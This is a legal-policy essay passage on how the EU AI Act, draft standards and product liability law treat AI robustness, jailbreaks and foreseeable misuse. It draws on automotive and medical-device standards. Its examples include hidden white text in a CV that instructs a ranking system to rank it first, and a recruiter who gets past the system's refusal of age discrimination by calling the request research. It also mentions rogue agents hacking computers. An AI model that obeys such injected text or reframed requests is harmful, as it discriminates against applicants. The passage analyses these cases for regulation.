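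Nolte and colleagues match Article 15(4) to what researchers call natural robustness, and Article 15(5) to adversarial robustness. Suppose an employer uses a language model to rank job applications. If one CV has an unusual layout and the system reads its columns in the wrong order, Article 15(4) applies. Article 15(5) applies when an applicant hides white text telling the system to rank their CV first. A third applicant unknowingly uses a CV template that contains the same hidden text, so the system receives the same instruction from an innocent person as from a hostile one. Which provision covers the third CV may depend on whether the law considers the purpose of the applicant or of the template's author.

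The choice of provision could matter because "as resilient as possible" sounds stricter than "resilient". Nolte and colleagues suggest that lawmakers worded the provisions differently because a provider (the Act's term for a system's maker) mostly controls the causes of accidental failures but has less control over attackers. This explanation is only partly convincing, since a provider doesn't control the weather or the layout of people's CVs either. A better reason may be that, as they also say, nobody can foresee every attack and attackers keep adapting to defences.

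In practice the difference may be small. The Act limits both duties by the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, and it allows some risk to remain. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes tests for when a provider has done enough. It draws on the safety engineering rule that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable, so a provider should keep reducing a risk until the next step would cost grossly more than it is worth. This is stricter than the cost-benefit test that American courts use, because a provider might have to take a precaution that costs somewhat more than the harm it prevents.

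Article 15 also sets no minimum score, and Nolte and colleagues point out that a system may look more robust under some accuracy metrics than others. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 applicants are suitable for a job. On ordinary CVs, the system finds 40 of them and wrongly selects 30 others, so it judges 96% of applicants correctly. On CVs with unusual layouts, it finds only 20 and wrongly selects 20 others, so it judges 95% correctly. Its accuracy falls by one percentage point, but the share of suitable applicants it finds halves. The provider must declare the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use, but largely chooses them itself.

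The Act regulates whole systems, whereas most research tests models. Nolte and colleagues think a provider should assess each component separately and then combine the results. That would help to locate a weakness, but the combined figure could be misleading. A test of recognition software alone, for example, would have missed the memory for signs that seems to have protected the commercial cars in Wang and colleagues' experiment. (Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules. The Act tells the Commission to take its requirements into account when it updates those rules.)

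### A conflict with the Cybersecurity Act

The EU had already defined cybersecurity in its Cybersecurity Act of 2019, without dividing threats by intent. Under that law, a cyber threat is any potential circumstance, event or action that could damage or disrupt a system or harm people, so both a flood in a server room and an act of sabotage would qualify. The AI Act, by contrast, would treat the flood as a robustness issue and the sabotage as a cybersecurity issue.

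Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a system certified under the Cybersecurity Act is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them. Nolte and colleagues argue that this seems to bring the Cybersecurity Act's broader definition into the AI Act, even though Article 15 assumes the narrower one. A provider whose certificate covers both floods and sabotage couldn't be sure whether the part about floods counts towards Article 15(5), or whether the provider has to prove the same thing again under Article 15(4).

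Earlier EU documents on AI did not make this division. The 2019 ethics guidelines that the Act builds on included resistance to attacks under technical robustness. The Commission moved it to cybersecurity in its first draft of the Act, in 2021, but one of the final Act's recitals, which explain the purpose of the binding articles, still uses the older meaning of technical robustness.

Nolte and colleagues suggest a test for another unclear term in the Act, "AI-specific" vulnerabilities, for which it lists particular countermeasures. A vulnerability is AI-specific if replacing the AI model with rules written by people would remove it. The hidden instruction exploits an AI-specific vulnerability, because a program that only counts keywords would not follow it. But an applicant could also fill a CV with invisible keywords, which would work on the simpler program too. The employer needs protection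 from both, but only the hidden instruction would call for the AI-specific countermeasures.

### When the user is the attacker

Suppose that a recruiter asks the ranking system to favour applicants under 35. The system refuses, so the recruiter describes the request as a research exercise, and the system complies. This is a jailbreak, but it doesn't fit easily into either provision. The request isn't a fault in the system, and the recruiter isn't plainly an unauthorised third party, because the employer bought the system for recruiters to use.

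Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity, since they exploit a vulnerability to get past a safety constraint. European standards bodies have taken a similar approach in a draft standard for Article 15(5), CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). It classifies "direct prompt injection" as an attack in which an attacker gives the system crafted instructions to influence its behaviour "contrary to its intended use". This definition doesn't depend on whether the person had permission to use the system. However, the same draft defines cybersecurity for AI systems as resilience against "malicious third parties", a phrase from one of the Act's recitals. The recruiter's message could therefore count as an attack under the first definition but fall outside the standard's subject under the second.

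A lawyer could also argue that Article 15(4) applies, because it mentions errors that arise from a system's "interaction with natural persons". The error would be treating the recruiter's input as true, and the stricter wording would apply. This reading seems strained, because the recruiter caused the failure on purpose and the rest of the provision is about accidental failures.

Article 9 fits better. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk-management process throughout the system's life and to estimate the risks from intended use and from *reasonably foreseeable misuse*. Article 3(13) defines such misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The draft standard on risk management, published in sample form by the Slovenian standards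 institute, SIST (2026), adds a note that the misuse "can be intentional or unintentional". Under Article 9, nobody has to decide whether the recruiter is a third party, because a provider of hiring software can expect some recruiters to discriminate and some of those to rephrase a request that the system refused.

This route has two weaknesses. First, Article 9 requires providers to evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse, but it explicitly requires countermeasures only for risks that arise in intended use. Second, a recital says that providers don't have to give a system extra training to address foreseeable misuse, though it encourages them to consider doing so. Other provisions partly fill the gap. For example, human oversight must aim to reduce the risks of foreseeable misuse, and the instructions must warn about them. A warning would do little to stop this recruiter, who already knows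 that the request is wrong.

The draft from SIST goes further than Article 9's wording by having providers set criteria for acceptable risk that cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. But it "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so two providers could follow the same process and accept very different numbers of successful jailbreaks.

General chatbots such as ChatGPT usually fall outside these rules because their makers don't offer them for a high-risk purpose, but the Act does regulate the models behind them. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must carry out adversarial testing, reduce serious risks and protect the model from theft and tampering. Adversarial testing avoids the problem of the third party, since a tester can act as either a user or an outsider. But the duty concerns systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm, so it may not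 cover a jailbreak that harms one person.

### Later dates and unfinished standards

The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, that article will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed fields such as employment and policing, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

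The delay occurred partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A provider that follows a *harmonised standard*, meaning one the Commission has accepted and listed in the EU's official journal, gets a legal presumption that its system meets the corresponding requirement. A provider can use another method, but must then show that the method is good enough. What "resilient" means in practice will therefore depend largely on the standards.

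The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, says that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management (how a provider organises its work), appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Germany's public consultation on the risk-management draft ran until November 11, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The Commission's draft guidelines described in Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* cover which systems count as high-risk and what providers must disclose, not how robust a system has to be.

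CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity draft defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" that makes the system behave in a significantly different and unwanted way. This differs from the Act's definition, which depends on the designer's purpose rather than the input's form. Read literally, the draft's definition includes a CV whose ranking changes because of an accidental typing error, but excludes attacks that look nothing like an ordinary CV or exactly like one. A provider would still have to consider those attacks, because the draft's broader category of "model evasion" covers any attack that changes a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. But a tester who started from the narrower definition might test only small changes, a practice Gilmer and colleagues warned against in 2018.

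Other parts of the draft come closer to a complete threat model. The draft has separate clauses on identifying relevant attacks, designing tests, stating what the attacker knows and setting acceptance criteria. It also acknowledges that no measure can stop every attack, and it lets a provider replace a technique that isn't reasonably attainable if the provider justifies this in writing. This flexibility is sensible while methods are changing quickly, but it could let providers avoid expensive tests unless a regulator reads the justification critically.

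Few outsiders can follow how the standards bodies make these choices. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). More openness would be useful, because an acceptance criterion can exclude as many failures from a safety claim as a clause in the law can.

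### Defects under the new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act sets out what providers must do before they sell a system. A separate EU law, the Product Liability Directive of 2024, determines who pays when a product harms someone. It applies to products, expressly including software, that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and it covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. A patient could claim under the Directive for an injury caused by diagnostic software, but an applicant who lost a job because of a biased ranking could not claim for that loss.

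A product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning after sale, and any relevant cybersecurity requirements. Under a recital, foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator losing concentration or the behaviour of children, and a warning can't by itself make a defective product safe. Ralph Kampen, the Louisiana driver who crawled under a jacked-up car without reading the manual, would probably have had a better chance under this rule, although a court could still have found his behaviour unreasonable.

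Under the Directive, a maker's liability to the victim does not fall when a defect and a third party's act together cause the harm. The recitals give the example of somebody who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. But if the injured person was partly at fault, a court may reduce or remove the maker's liability. Suppose an attacker uses a security flaw to change the dose on an insulin pump, and the patient suffers €100,000 of harm. If the flaw makes the pump defective, the maker owes the full €100,000. If the patient had instead deliberately bypassed a safety limit to set the same dose, the maker might owe much less or nothing.

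This differs sharply from the American case over the World Trade Center bombing, in which fertiliser makers escaped liability because the criminals' acts broke the chain of causation. But the victim must still prove a defect. A fertiliser that farmers can use safely might not be defective in Europe either, and a pump might not be defective merely because a team of experts could break into it after a year of work. A court may therefore still consider the attacker's effort when it decides how much security people are entitled to expect.

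The Directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or that the harm came from an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use. Once Article 15 applies, a system that doesn't meet its requirements could trigger the first presumption. The vagueness of "as resilient as possible" would then become a problem for courts in private lawsuits as well as for regulators.

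### How engineers define foreseeable use

Courts interpret what "foreseeable" means in a law, but engineers have to turn it into a list of things to test. Medical device and car manufacturers have been doing this for longer than chatbot developers.

IEC 62366-1, an international standard on the usability of medical devices, counts an action as *abnormal use* only if the user deliberately goes against normal use and the maker has no further reasonable way to control the risk through the design of the user interface. Typing 50 instead of 5 into an infusion pump by mistake is a *use error*, which the maker has to design for. A nurse who silences an alarm on purpose meets the first condition, but the maker can't dismiss the action as abnormal use if it could reasonably have designed the interface to stop the alarm from staying silent. Even when both conditions hold, the maker has to consider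 protections outside the user interface.

The second condition prevents a maker from excluding an action just because it was deliberate. Under the same test, the provider would have to show that no reasonable change to the system would have stopped the recruiter's jailbreak. People could still argue about what is reasonable, but they would be arguing about designs they could build and test rather than about the recruiter's state of mind.

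ISO 21448 covers dangers that driver-assistance and automated driving systems cause without any part breaking, for example when low sun washes out a camera's image. It sorts driving situations by whether they are dangerous and whether the maker knows about them. The maker reduces the known dangers through redesign, then searches for unknown ones until it has evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard includes reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as trusting the system too much and not watching the road. It excludes cyberattacks, which have their own standard, and deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, which it calls *feature abuse*.

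ISO 21448's exclusion of feature abuse is harder to defend. Some drivers have hung weights on the steering wheel so that the car wrongly detects a hand, and companies have sold devices that do this. The practice is deliberate and clearly violates the intended use, but it is easy to foresee. A maker that treated it as feature abuse could follow ISO 21448 and still fail to consider a danger that a court would expect it to know about. The draft AI standard's note on intentional misuse avoids this problem.

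### Which collisions must a car avoid?

UN Regulation No. 157 sets the rules for cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane without the driver's constant attention. Such a car must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". For one common danger, a slower car that cuts in from the next lane, the regulation turns this phrase into a formula. The automated car must avoid a collision if

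TTC > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35.

Here v is the difference between the two cars' speeds in metres per second. TTC, the *time to collision*, is the gap between the cars divided by v, measured when the other car's front wheel is 30 cm past the lane marking. The 6 is a braking rate in metres per second squared, and 0.35 is a delay in seconds before the brakes take full effect. The duty applies only if the other car keeps a steady speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

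The formula follows from ordinary mechanics. The car needs a distance of v² / 12 to lose a speed difference of v while braking at 6. During the delay it closes another 0.35 × v. Dividing the total by v gives the right-hand side.

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other car at 30 km/h. Then v is 30 km/h, or 8.33 metres per second, and

TTC > 8.33 / 12 + 0.35 ≈ 1.04 seconds,

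which corresponds to a gap of

8.33 × 1.04 ≈ 8.7 metres.

This rule counts a collision as a failure by the automated car if the other car cuts in 10 metres ahead, but not if it cuts in 7 metres ahead. At a speed difference of 60 km/h, the critical gap grows to about 29 metres.

The formula does not take into account why the other driver cut in. It treats a driver who didn't look the same as one who wants to stage a crash for the insurance money, if they leave the same gap. The rule also makes no exception for the other car's appearance, so a pattern on its bodywork that confuses the cameras would not excuse a collision. Manufacturers know the limit in advance, and a track test can show whether a car meets it.

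A fraudster who knows this limit could cut in at 8 metres every time, just inside the critical gap, and the formula would never require the car to avoid the collision. The regulation partly guards against this with a general duty to avoid any collision that the car can safely avoid. It also has separate requirements on cyberattacks. But the formula works best as a standard for ordinary traffic, where few people choose their gap to defeat it.

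IEEE 2846 applies the same approach to more situations. It lists the assumptions that a safety model for automated driving must make about other road users, such as how hard the car ahead might brake, but leaves the values to makers and regulators. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The car behind takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If it assumes that the car ahead will brake at no more than b, a simple model gives the gap it needs:

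gap = 30 × 0.5 + 30² / (2 × 6) − 30² / (2b) = 90 − 450 / b metres.

With b = 6 the gap is 15 metres, and with b = 9 it is 40 metres. To allow for the car ahead hitting a wall and stopping instantly, the car behind needs 90 metres. Other drivers would keep moving into a gap that long, and the car would have to fall back each time. A maker might therefore reasonably choose b = 9 and publish the figure. If its car then hit one that had braked at 8, the collision would refute the maker's claim. A collision with a car that had hit a wall would fall outside the claim, and the public could judge whether the claim was too narrow.

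A similar formula would be hard to write for a chatbot. Speed, distance and braking have units, and physics connects them to the harm, but no comparable quantity measures how misleading a request is. The number of attempts or hours of expert work may be the nearest equivalent. IEC 62366-1 is easier to adapt because its test depends on what else the maker could have done and does not require measuring the user's behaviour.

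### A proposal in the US Senate

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act or the Product Liability Directive. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue developers over defects. A year later, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, they wanted both makers and users to be liable, and argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent harms such as cyberattacks by rogue AI agents.

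No such law is in force. If Congress doesn't pass a bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the bill lapses and its supporters have to introduce it again.

The senators' main example also stretches the word "misuse". If an agent breaks into a company's computers after its user gave it a harmless task, the user hasn't misused it, and there may be no adversarial input. The maker's responsibility would then depend on whether it should have expected the agent to behave that way. If a user disguised a request to make the agent attack, the law would have to divide responsibility between the user and the maker. A civil court can do that by assigning percentages of fault, as the jury did in the Tesla case. A criminal statute has to make clear in advance what it forbids, so one that punished makers for "foreseeable misuse" without defining it could be challenged as too vague.
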